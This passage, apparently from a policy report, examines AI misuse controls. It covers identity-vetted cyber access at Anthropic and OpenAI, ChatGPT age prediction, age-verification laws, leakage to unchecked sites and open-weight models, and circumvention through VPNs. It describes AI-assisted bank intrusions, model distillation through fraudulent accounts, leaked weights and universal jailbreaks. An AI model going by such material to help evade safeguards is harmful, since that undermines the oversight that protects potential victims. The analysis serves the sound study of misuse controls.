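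Applicants for this tier must also attest that they run background checks on staff, control the devices their staff use and protect logins against phishing. Anthropic can check an accreditation in a public register, but it largely has to trust applicants' attestations.

Every tier prohibits some activities, including the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system so that nobody else can use it), damage in the physical world, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also forbids any request with stated malicious intent. Because a competent attacker won't reveal such intent, the company looks at the applicant as well as the request. Approval covers only cybersecurity, so a vetted tester who asks about dangerous biology faces the same safeguards as anyone else.

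Members also have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default human reviewers may examine conversations that its software flags. Organisations that already had an exemption from data retention can keep it for internal work. *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the bargain as closer surveillance in exchange for access without the usual filters. That is a reasonable description, except that approved members still run into some refusals.

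Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new review for the models they already use. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or force an organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Honest defenders may therefore be refused access because of their country or line of business.

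Defenders can also benefit from a powerful model without being vetted. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced tools that run the model in the background and return only a finished product, such as a suggested patch. Users never instruct the model directly, so they have much less scope to steer it towards an attack. This weakens the claim that a company can protect against misuse and keep a model useful only if it knows who the user is. But a list of flaws is also valuable to an attacker, so the company still has to make sure customers scan only their own code. Testers whose job is to imitate attackers also need more than a list of patches.

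### OpenAI's wider door

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with more emphasis on admitting large numbers of users. By April it was extending the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview to the few dozen organisations it had chosen. OpenAI wanted objective criteria and automated checks because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

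The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals for work such as analysing malicious software and checking patches. Daybreak Red, for advanced testing, accepts only organisations and includes models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires an additional approval.

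An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, pay for a subscription and pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this check includes a government ID, customer screening of the kind banks use, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Individuals must also sign in with strong account protection, including a physical security key. The identity check shows that a real person opened the account, and the key helps ensure that the same person is still using it. Without the key, a thief who stole the password would also get the owner's trusted access.

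The two companies' policies have since become more similar. Anthropic now accepts individuals and aims to answer them within two days. OpenAI has become stricter with its strongest general models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse Blue members as often as they refuse the public, and refuse only Red members less often. Both companies also reserve their highest tiers for organisations, so even a skilled independent researcher can't get access to them directly.

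Anthropic and OpenAI still differ on client work. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models to serve clients, provided the clients receive only finished work. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal use and sends firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. The US government also has a role in Anthropic's top tier, and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak mentions no equivalent.

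### Guessing age from conversation

Many chatbot companies forbid young children to use their services, but *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) points out that such a policy has little effect unless the company knows which users are children. OpenAI tries to infer this. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals its software uses, including the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later.

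Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has given users it believes are minors a separate version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users get this version if the company's system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. It has stronger protections around self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content. OpenAI also wants it to avoid romantic language and never to suggest that it has feelings. A parent with a linked account can set quiet hours and receives a warning in some high-risk situations. If a teenager seems to be avoiding homework, ChatGPT can redirect them to a step-by-step study mode, which helps some teenagers but would irritate most adults.

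An adult whom the software wrongly classifies as a teenager can correct the error through Persona, a company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. People can keep using the teenage version without proving their age, so errors are less harmful than they would be on a site that turned people away.

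It is much less clear how often the software errs. OpenAI's guide says only that age prediction "is not perfect", and the announcement of the teenage version gives no error rate. The best-known figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, reported that the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder put the number of minors using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. If the 12% applied to all of them, the system would have missed about 12 million. The 12% figure predates the teenage version, so the present error rate could be lower or higher.

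Mistaking adults for minors matters too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck with the restrictions for teenagers, but complaints can't be used to work out how common the error is. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors and that the software misses 12 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults, the teenage version will contain 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of its users will be adults placed there by mistake. Outsiders would need both error rates, preferably for each age, to judge such a system.

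### Whether the law should require age checks for chatbots

Parents, politicians of both American parties and even pornography companies agree in principle that companies should keep sexually explicit material away from children, according to *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The dispute is over whether the law should make chatbot companies check every user's age to achieve this. By August 2026, American states had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots. In Congress, the GUARD Act would require age verification for AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) and ban minors from them.

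Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that age verification is the wrong tool. Users who are asked to state their age can easily lie. Identity documents are more reliable, but requiring them forces adults to give up their anonymity and shuts out those without documents. Laws that apply only to sexual or violent conversations also have to define them, and Ambrose asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation or a historical war would count. A company that fears a lawsuit might then block too much, including material that a parent would have allowed.

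A ban would also deprive some teenagers of help at night or of a private place to discuss something they can't raise at home. Ambrose cites a finding that one in eight American adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice, and notes that more than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals. The loss of this support is a persuasive objection to a ban but a much weaker one to a separate version for teenagers, which still answers them.

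Instead, Ambrose wants operating systems to offer an optional "child flag". A parent would switch it on once, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child. Adults wouldn't have to do or reveal anything. This is narrower than California's new law, which requires operating systems to ask for an age.

Ambrose objects to making age checks compulsory, but the same report recommends OpenAI's age prediction as an example of good voluntary practice and calls estimation less invasive than showing identity documents. The digital-rights group EFF expects companies that are liable for mistakes under the CHATBOT Act, a bill in Congress, to demand documents or face scans even if the law doesn't specify a method.

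Supporters of age checks reply that an optional flag protects only children whose parents know about it and use it. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot made by Character.AI. She told a Senate subcommittee that an age rating in an app store was not enough and asked for "proper age verification" to keep under-18s off chatbots, according to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* accepts that teaching children about technology is useful but argues that the technology is too persuasive for families to manage without binding rules.

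One federal proposal, the SAFE KIDS Act, tries to address some of the privacy objections. According to the Office of Senator Curtis (2026), it would let companies use age estimation or reliable signals from other sources, and it would limit the data they collect and keep. Companies would have to treat every unverified user as a child.

Much of the disagreement is over how a company should treat users whose age it doesn't know. With ITIF's flag, it assumes that an unmarked user is an adult, so children go unprotected if inattentive parents don't set the flag. The SAFE KIDS Act has companies treat unverified users as children, which means adults must either prove their age or accept a restricted service. Age estimation can reduce that burden, because few 30-year-olds would need to show a document, though many 22-year-olds would.

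The second default seems tolerable if the restricted service is still a useful chatbot with some subjects removed, but ITIF has the better argument if there is no service at all. The revised CHAT Act, a bill that Ambrose largely welcomes, drops an earlier ban on minors using companions without a parent's registration and instead relies on self-reported age, with protective settings for minors. Even a good check establishes only which rules apply. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* calls age verification "a starting point rather than a catch-all solution", since the version for children also has to be safe.

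### What a name adds

Identity checks can keep the wrong people out, and they can also deter misuse by people who are let in, since someone who has handed over a passport may hesitate to break the rules. They also make account monitoring more effective, because a banned user can't simply open a new account, and users can't simply spread suspicious requests over several accounts. If an attack does happen, police may have a name to start from.

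An age check provides little of this, often by design. Once Persona deletes a user's selfie and licence, OpenAI holds only a date of birth or an age estimate, which does not help identify a fraudster. The cyber programmes collect much more. OpenAI's terms, for instance, make most customers pay for losses that others suffer through misuse of the customer's approved credentials, and remove the usual limits on that liability. That gives a security firm a strong reason to supervise its staff, but is less of a deterrent to a criminal who applied under a false name and never expected to pay.

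There is little evidence that identity checks deliver these benefits. Neither company's description of its programme includes how many members it has expelled, how many came back, or any case in which a verified name helped investigators. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the extra information it requires is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and presents vetting as an addition to its other safeguards. The Google experiment on warnings offers some indirect support for deterrence, since a message that emphasised consequences reduced repeat searches for child abuse material. But the message also offered help, and the searchers had not given their names.

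Investigators can also connect cases without knowing anyone's name. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) gives internal labels to groups seen abusing the company's models. A label lets analysts recognise a group that returns, but prosecutors need a person or company to charge. A verified identity could show who that is, provided it is genuine and the attacker isn't using a borrowed or stolen account.

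Lasting exclusion is a drawback when the company made the mistake. In 2026 OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of an error in its verification process, apologised, and asked them to apply again. One user reported on the company's forum that they had had access for more than a month, lost it through this error and then failed the new check (*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, 2026). OpenAI's support staff can't override such a decision or explain the checks behind it. An honest researcher in that position is shut out just as an attacker would be, and can't regain access by opening another account.

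## Does misuse move to models and sites outside the control?

Someone who fails an identity check or gets a refusal can look for another model. Critics of controls on hosted models expect such users to find one quickly. They argue that if a free substitute is nearly as good, the controls mostly inconvenience people who obey the rules. Supporters reply that substitutes are worse or harder to use, so a control delays misuse or makes it less harmful even if it can't end it. Much of the dispute is over what share of blocked users carry on elsewhere. Researchers have measured this far better for pornography sites than for AI.

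### Traffic after Britain's age checks

Since July 2025, British law has required sites where users share pornography to check visitors' ages. A year later the regulator, Ofcom, published its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), which includes estimates of traffic to 58 sites between April 2025 and January 2026. Visitor numbers fell sharply at the sites that introduced checks in July. Of 17 sites that never introduced them, 10 gained visitors, by between about 8% and 365%. The largest percentage gains were at sites that started with very few visitors. One site went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000.

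Those gains can't account for most of the losses, because total traffic to the 17 sites without checks was broadly stable. Some visitors may have gone to other pornography sites, since Ofcom estimates that people in Britain visit around 20,000 of them. Others may have watched less, or used a VPN that the traffic estimates missed. Most importantly, the figures don't separate children from adults, so the losses may include adults who left because they didn't want to show their face to a camera.

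There are also signs of a slower move to sites without controls. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had age checks and 10 more blocked British visitors, according to Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026). But the number with checks had been falling since January, as sites without them entered the top 100. Ofcom concludes that checks work at individual sites but not yet across the sector.

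### What children's devices recorded

Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) used tracking software to record how 701 children aged 8 to 14 used their phones, tablets and computers. Each child was tracked for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026, when the age-check rules were already in force. Fifty-four children (8%) visited a pornography site, and half of them reached only sites with age checks.

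In its announcement, Ofcom describes the 8% as children who "attempt to access porn". This is a little too strong, because the study counted any visit of at least one second, including an advertisement that opened by itself. Still, many visits were clearly deliberate, since 62% of the children who visited these sites came directly from a search engine at least once.

About 65% of visits lasted less than 10 seconds and another 22% lasted between 10 and 30 seconds. Ofcom suggests that children were moving from site to site in search of one that would let them in. This is plausible, but short visits are weak evidence that the checks stopped anyone. At the two most widely visited sites without checks, 58% and 75% of visits also lasted less than 10 seconds, compared with 41% at Pornhub, which showed nothing until a visitor passed a check.

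Substitutes were easy to find. Of the 257 pornography sites the children visited, 121 (47%) had no age check, 118 had one and 18 blocked British visitors. But the sites without checks received only 28% of the visits (1,137 of 4,062) and about a quarter of the time spent.

These totals leave out one child, who made 1,441 visits to seven sites without checks and spent more time on pornography than all the other children combined. Ofcom reported this child separately to avoid distorting the averages. That makes sense for describing a typical child, but a measure of leakage has to include heavy users. With this child included, sites without checks accounted for 47% of visits and more than half of the time spent. The child may always have preferred those sites, so these figures aren't evidence that use moved there. They do show that a control can miss a lot of activity even when most of the people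 it covers seem to respond well.

Only five children visited pornography sites in both this study and an earlier one. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8 after it introduced checks, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy had used only Pornhub in the first study, for 26 minutes. Pornhub's check worked for him, but in the second study he tried 25 sites and spent an hour on them, more than twice as long as before, including 25 minutes on a single site without a check. Five children are far too few to generalise from, and all of them were older the second time.

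The larger sample has limits too. Sampling error alone means the true share of visitors could be from about 6% to 10%. The families had volunteered and the children knew they were being tracked, which may have changed their behaviour. The software missed games consoles, Chromebooks and some VPN use, and the study excluded 15- to 17-year-olds, who may be more interested and more resourceful. Ofcom also changed its recruitment and checking between the two studies, so it doesn't compare the full samples. The study therefore can't show whether fewer children reached pornography after the law than before it.

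### A hundred hours of viewing in America

American states offer a better comparison because they introduced similar laws at different times. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) uses Google search data to compare states that passed a law with synthetic controls, which combine data from states without one to estimate how searches would have developed otherwise. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were 51% lower than expected. Searches for its main rival, which did not comply, were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPN services were 23.6% higher.

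Searches for the first site fell 51% and searches for the rival rose 48.1%, but these are percentages of different totals, so they don't show that nearly everyone moved to the rival. If the first site had started with twice as many searches, it would have lost about twice as many as the rival gained. Lang and colleagues think that total consumption probably fell. They found that searches tracked visits well in earlier years, but a search doesn't show whether the person got in or how long they stayed.

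Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured time directly. They used browsing records from about 555,000 American computers and phones between 2022 and 2024, and compared states where Pornhub had closed with states where it was still open. The records showed visits to a site even when the user had a VPN. This is what became of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest pornography sites:

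| What happened | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never complied | 50 |
| Continued on sites that complied, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from sites that complied to sites that didn't | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

These figures fit the removal formula. The restrictions covered about 51% of viewing time (*c* = 0.51), people got past them for 59% of that (*b* = 0.59), and half of what the restrictions stopped moved elsewhere (*s* = 0.5), which gives a removal of about 10%. Of the 90 hours that continued, 30 were circumvention and 60 were leakage. Only 10 of the 60 hours of leakage had moved in response to the restrictions, and the other 50 had been on sites outside their practical reach from the start.

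Most of the leakage in this case came from incomplete coverage rather than from users moving between sites. Almost all the time that users did shift went to XVideos and XNXX, two large sites that ignored the American laws during the study. Both had age checks in Britain by the time of Ofcom's tracking study, so a British teenager who leaves Pornhub has to look further for a substitute than an American did in 2024, though not very far. In Ofcom's May 2026 test of general searches for pornography on Google, 90% returned at least one unprotected site on the first page.

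In most of these American states, Pornhub blocked everyone instead of checking ages, and the people in the study were all adults. The 10 hours that stopped were therefore lawful viewing by people the laws weren't meant to restrict. In this comparison, they count as over-blocking, not prevented misuse, which supports the critics' complaint about the law-abiding.

The effect on minors could be larger or smaller. Brown and colleagues found that adults under 25 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing on home computers fell more in households with children than in those without. The records also miss private browsing and come mostly from computers, while most people watch pornography on phones. Still, total viewing fell by no more than 15% in any group the researchers examined.

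### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

An AI user whose request is refused may not find such a close substitute. That depends partly on how long open-weight models take to match hosted ones. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year in early 2026. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated an average of about three months, and AISI gave a range of four to eight months. Such figures mostly come from general tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, so they may not hold for dangerous skills.

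OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss give a rough idea of how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones in biology. The version trained for misuse came close to o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. An attacker without the expertise and budget that the tests assumed would have been further behind. The lag was also longer than four months if other hosted models had overtaken o3 by then.

A lag of months matters only if the misuse needs the newest abilities. Open-weight models have long been able to write convincing fraudulent emails, so a fraudster loses little by using a model from last year. Someone trying to break into a well-defended network may need the best model available. A control on a leading hosted model can prevent only misuse that free models don't make possible and misuse that people give up because switching is a nuisance. For sexual deepfakes, there is almost none of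 the first kind, since open-weight models are already the main tools.

Supporters of controls often say that a lag buys time, and its value depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have the model repair enough of them to halve the potential monthly harm every *h* months. If a control keeps attackers from the ability until an equally good open-weight model appears after *L* months, the share of the total harm that remains is

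2^(−*L*/*h*).

With *h* = 6, a lag of six months halves the harm, and a lag of three months leaves 71% of it. If defences take three years to halve the harm, which may be realistic for some biological threats, a six-month lag leaves 89%. The calculation generously assumes that the control works perfectly until the substitute arrives. If nobody repairs anything during a six-month lag, attackers do the same harm six months later, so giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, is an important part of the argument for delay.

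### Leaked weights and copied answers

A leak can end the lag at once. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan, and anyone could download them. In January 2024 the French company Mistral acknowledged that an early customer's employee had leaked a version of one of Mistral's older models.

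The Mistral leak required no break-in because the customer already had a copy, and the LLaMA leak apparently required none either. Neither model was the best of its time, so the leaks gave people more substitutes but not the leading model. A leak of a leading model would weaken the supporters' case much more, because anyone with enough computing power to run the copy would have a perfect substitute.

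Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training another model on its answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford trained the smallest version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for under $600. In a small blind comparison, people preferred the copy's answers about as often as the original's. Later that year, a team at Berkeley found that such copies picked up the original's style much more easily than its knowledge, and that this misled the people who rated them. A cheap copy may therefore be good enough to write a fraudulent message but still give wrong answers about chemistry.

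Copying on a larger scale may transfer more ability. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were after skills such as programming and the use of software tools. If the accusation is right, weak checks on who opens an account can shorten the lag that gives the control its value. A classifier offers some protection, because copiers can't train on answers that the classifier blocks. But general programming ability is also useful for hacking, and no classifier can withhold that ability from paying customers.

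### What the gated models added in South Korea

Intrusions at South Korean banks in autumn 2026 show how an attacker can combine free and commercial AI. The attacker stole data from several financial firms between late September and early October. The American security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reported that regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 firms that exposed the data of roughly 100,000 people, though this attacker may not have been responsible for all of them.

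The main tool was ARTEX, an open-source program from China that uses a language model to test computer systems for weaknesses. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker ran it mainly with the Chinese model DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the commercial model Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can work with other companies' models. The attacker asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds that the attacker asked Claude to draft a CV for a security researcher.

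On this evidence, AI made a large difference overall, but the gated models contributed little to it. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Moon that the attacker was relatively unskilled and that AI had enabled "all of it." Most of that help seems to have come from ARTEX and DeepSeek. If Anthropic had refused every request, the attacker would probably still have broken in but would have had to find buyers another way. Grok's contribution is harder to judge because nobody has published which steps it helped with.

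The case does not clearly show leakage, because the attacker's reason for choosing DeepSeek is unknown. The attacker may have chosen it because Claude refused to help with the intrusions, in which case Anthropic's controls worked and the misuse moved. But DeepSeek may just have been cheaper or better suited to ARTEX, and then the choice would not be evidence about controls. It is also unclear whether the attacker downloaded the Chinese models or used them through a hosted service. The attacker could have downloaded at least GLM-5.3, because Z.AI had already published its weights. If the attacker used hosted services, the misuse moved to another operator with weaker controls, and that operator could have closed the account.

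Meyers said the affected systems had poor security, and that several firms were breached through systems for staff or loan brokers rather than their core banking platforms. A moderately capable model was enough for such targets, so the attacker's success doesn't show that a free model would do as well against a carefully defended bank, where a leading model might help an attacker much more.

The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reported that the developer of ARTEX made it closed-source after the attacks and promised to stop releasing public versions and providing support. This will keep future improvements from attackers and may discourage newcomers who can't find the program. But people who already have it can keep using it, as they can with a published model.

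CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It also could not firmly connect the personal details in the AI conversations to the attacker (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). This uncertainty doesn't affect the record of which tools were used, but it makes it difficult to ask the attacker why they used each one.

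### Is a leading model like a pornography site?

Critics who cite age checks as a warning for AI assume that the substitutes are comparable. One free pornography site is much like another, visitors can switch in seconds, and many sites have no age checks. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-verification companies' software on more than 1,500 websites in Georgia and Texas but judged compliance with the states' laws to be low.

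Switching models can be harder than switching pornography sites. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, and removing a model's refusals may also make it less capable. An attacker may also have to connect the model to other software before it can do anything useful. These obstacles should make *s*, the share of stopped attempts that move elsewhere, lower for a difficult cyberattack than for pornography. Half of the viewing that the American restrictions stopped did not reappear on another site, even though the other sites were nearly perfect substitutes. Casual fraudsters may also give up when a chatbot refuses them, though nobody has shown that they do.

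Other differences favour the critics. Open-weight models improve much faster than pornography sites without age checks, so a substitute that was useless for some crime in January may be adequate by August. Packaged tools like ARTEX remove much of the inconvenience of switching, because one skilled person connects the model to the other software and others can download the result. An attacker who expects to steal a lot of money will also put up with more trouble than a teenager looking for a video.

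Evidence from age checks is therefore a reasonable guide to misuse for which old or small models work well, such as fake nude images and routine scams, but a poor guide to misuse that depends on the leading models, for as long as they stay ahead. Both sides can be right about different crimes, so a single estimate of leakage for AI misuse would mix cases where a control on hosted models achieves almost nothing with cases where it may be the main obstacle.

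### Counting misuse across all models

A company can count the misuse it blocks but can't see what the same people do afterwards. Suppose that a new control covers the leading hosted models, and investigators count one type of AI-assisted attack for a year before and a year after it starts:

| Where the attacker got the help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models with the new control | 600 | 200 |
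| All other models | 400 | 650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 |

The companies could truthfully report that misuse of their models had fallen by two-thirds, even though misuse of other models had risen by more than 60% and total attacks had fallen by only 15%, from 1,000 to 850. The fall in the total doesn't measure the control's effect either, because attacks might have increased without it. If similar attacks that the control didn't affect grew by 10% over the same period, investigators would have expected 1,100 attacks without the control and could credit it with preventing 250 of them, or about 23%.

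Brown and colleagues followed the same devices across all pornography sites, whether or not a site complied with state restrictions, and compared these devices with devices in states without restrictions. Doing the same for AI would be harder because a hosted model's safeguards usually change worldwide at once. Companies could help by introducing a new control in some countries a few months before others, or by publishing exactly when the control began to cover each type of misuse.

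The count would also have to start from the harm, since no company's records cover every model. Police, banks and security firms would need to record which models an attacker used, though often they can't find out. CrowdStrike could name the models in the South Korean case because the attacker had left AI session records in open folders, and a sample of careless attackers may be a poor guide to careful ones. Investigators should record money lost or people affected as well as the number of attacks, because someone who moves to a less capable model may carry on but do less damage.

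If misuse of the controlled models falls sharply but total harm hardly changes, the critics are right about that type of misuse. If total harm falls by much more than in the comparison group, the supporters are right, at least until open-weight models catch up. Investigators would have to keep counting harm after that to learn whether the control prevented it or only postponed it.

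## How easily do people get past each control?

Someone who meets a control can go elsewhere or try to get past it. Arguments about getting past controls often confuse whether anyone can do it with how many people do. Experts can answer the first question by trying to beat the control, but answering the second takes surveys and records of real use.

AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every hosted model they examined, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many ordinary users get a jailbreak to work. Researchers have asked large samples of ordinary people about getting past only one of these controls, age checks.

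Survey counts of people who got past a check should also be divided by the number who tried, not by everyone surveyed. If 10 of 100 children tried and 5 succeeded, the check failed against half of those who tried. Dividing by all 100 would make it look stronger than it is. In the removal formula, *b* is the share of covered attempts that get through, so here it would be 0.5, not 0.05.

### What children say they have done

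In an Ofcom survey run from November 2025 to February 2026, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get round checks that ask for card details, a photo ID or a face scan. Only 5% said they had done so in the past 12 months, so about two-thirds of those who knew how hadn't done it in that time. But British law only began to require such checks widely in July 2025, so there were fewer checks to get round for part of those 12 months.

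BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a study for the British government, reported a figure nearly eight times as high. It surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026, and 39% said they had got round an age check at least once. Another 14% said they had tried and failed. But the question covered every kind of check, including tick boxes and requests for a date of birth. Only 45% of the children had ever met a stronger check, such as a face scan or a request for a document.

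Of the children who had got round a check, 60% had met a stronger one at some point, though not necessarily the one they got round. This means at most about 23% of all children had beaten a stronger check, not counting any who avoided one without ever seeing it, and the true share is probably well below that. About 24% of all children had pretended to be older, most often by giving a false date of birth. Of that group, 11% had used a relative's identity details, which is under 3% of all children.

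The surveys' findings conflict less when their questions are compared. The VPN industry commissioned one of the surveys, VPN Trust Initiative's *New YouGov research finds VPNs are not widely used by children* (2026).

| Survey | Ages | Period | What the children reported | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN Trust Initiative | 11–17 | 12 months | Used a VPN to reach content for older people | About 1% |
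| Ofcom, on VPNs | 11–17 | 6 months | Used a VPN to reach content or features with an age limit | 5% |
| Ofcom, on media use | 13–17 | 12 months | Got round a card, ID or face check | 5% |
| BMG Research | 11–17 | Ever | Changed their apparent location to pass a check | 10% |
| BMG Research | 11–17 | Ever | Got round any check, including a tick box | 39% |

VPN companies have an interest in a low number, but their 1% figure is also the narrowest measure. In the government study, 35% of the children who had changed their apparent location were looking for adult content the last time they did it. That is about 3.5% of all children, which is much closer to 1% than the headline figures are.

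BMG Research provides the closest equivalent to *b*, though none of these percentages is *b* itself. Out of every 100 children, 53 had tried to get round a check and 39 had succeeded at least once, which is nearly three-quarters of those who tried. Most of those who succeeded called it easy. Many of them only had to enter a date of birth, so these figures are weak evidence of how easily children get past face scans.

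More than half of the children (53%) had also chosen a site, app or game to avoid a check, and 37% had picked one because it had no check. This leakage was about as common as getting round a check. Some of those services may not have needed a check.

### How honest the answers are

Both Ofcom and BMG Research warn that children may not admit to breaking rules. In the government study, about 4% of all children said they had changed their apparent location to pass a check, although earlier in the survey they had not said they had ever used a VPN. BMG Research thinks the wording may explain this, because the later question stressed that individual answers would not be shared. If so, the earlier question missed two-fifths of the children who had changed their location. Some of them may instead have used settings other than a VPN and answered truthfully both times.

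Children may also exaggerate, since getting past a check is something to boast about. But they seem to tell researchers things they don't tell their parents. A quarter of parents knew their child had got round a check, and 14% were unaware of a success their child reported.

An average over all children can mislead even if everyone tells the truth. In the government study, 31% of 16- and 17-year-olds had ever used a VPN. In Ofcom's survey of people who had watched pornography online, 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had. They may have used one for other reasons, but the teenagers whom an age check most concerns are better equipped to avoid it than teenagers in general.

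### Who the extra VPN users are

Before the British rules took effect on 25 July 2025, about 1.2 million people in the country used a VPN app on a typical day. Since then the figure has been about 2.2 million, according to Ofcom's latest estimate, which points to a lasting change. An earlier series from another data supplier suggested a brief panic, with daily use doubling to about 1.5 million and then falling to 900,000 by November. Neither series shows who the users are or why they use VPNs.

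Children don't appear to explain most of the rise. In October 2025, 4% of parents told Ofcom that their child had started using a VPN in the previous three months. *Young peoples use of VPNs* (2025), a survey by the British online-safety charity Childnet, found that only slightly more children had started in the three months around the new rules than a year earlier. Cawthorne (2025) gives the shares as 23% and 21%, and reports that safety and privacy was the most common reason for using a VPN. Internet Matters, another British charity, found that 66% of the young VPN users it surveyed wanted to protect their data and 16% wanted to access restricted adult content, though it expects the 16% figure is too low.

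Many adults have a privacy reason to bypass age checks. Ofcom surveyed people who watch pornography and have ways of bypassing the checks, and 96% named at least one concern about personal data. An adult who uses a VPN to avoid showing a passport has bypassed the check, but the law isn't meant to keep adults out. A count of VPN users therefore overstates how badly age checks fail to protect children.

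Some circumvention may not be deliberate. When a parent had installed a VPN on every device in the home, a fifth of the children who used it said they had no particular reason and just left it on. If the VPN makes the household appear to be abroad, those children may never see a British age check. Parents pay for 43% of the VPNs that children currently use, but only 4% of children said a parent had actively helped them past a check.

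### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, a rare case of a government blocking a whole AI service that people in the country already relied on. It ended the block late that month, after OpenAI responded. The block had nothing to do with misuse, but it shows how quickly people look for a way round a control based on location.

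Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared Italy with other European Union countries after Italy banned ChatGPT, in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. On the first working day after the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52.2 percentage points higher than expected on Google's relative scale. The increase faded over the next three days. Overall use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, barely changed, but the number of people who reached it through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9% over the week.

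Searches show that people were interested, but not whether they succeeded, and the Tor users may have wanted something other than ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use itself. The searches may have faded because people found a way in and didn't need to search again, or because they gave up.

The best-known result from this episode has not lasted. The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian software developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky took this as a sign that developers had lost time getting round the ban. The fall appeared in one measure, releases of finished software, and only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation.

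The 2024 version, which replaced that paper, covered more than 36,000 developers and used different measures. It found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to record some work in the first two working days of the ban, possibly because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. There was therefore no general slump to recover from, and even a recovery would not have proved that people got past the ban, because other AI programming tools, such as GitHub Copilot, remained available.

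### What 154 adult sites failed to notice

Websites could do more about visitors who hide their location. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) examined 154 adult sites popular in Britain, France, Germany or Italy. Visitors who appeared to be in Britain met an age check on 69 of the sites, compared with 38 for France, seven for Germany and four for Italy.

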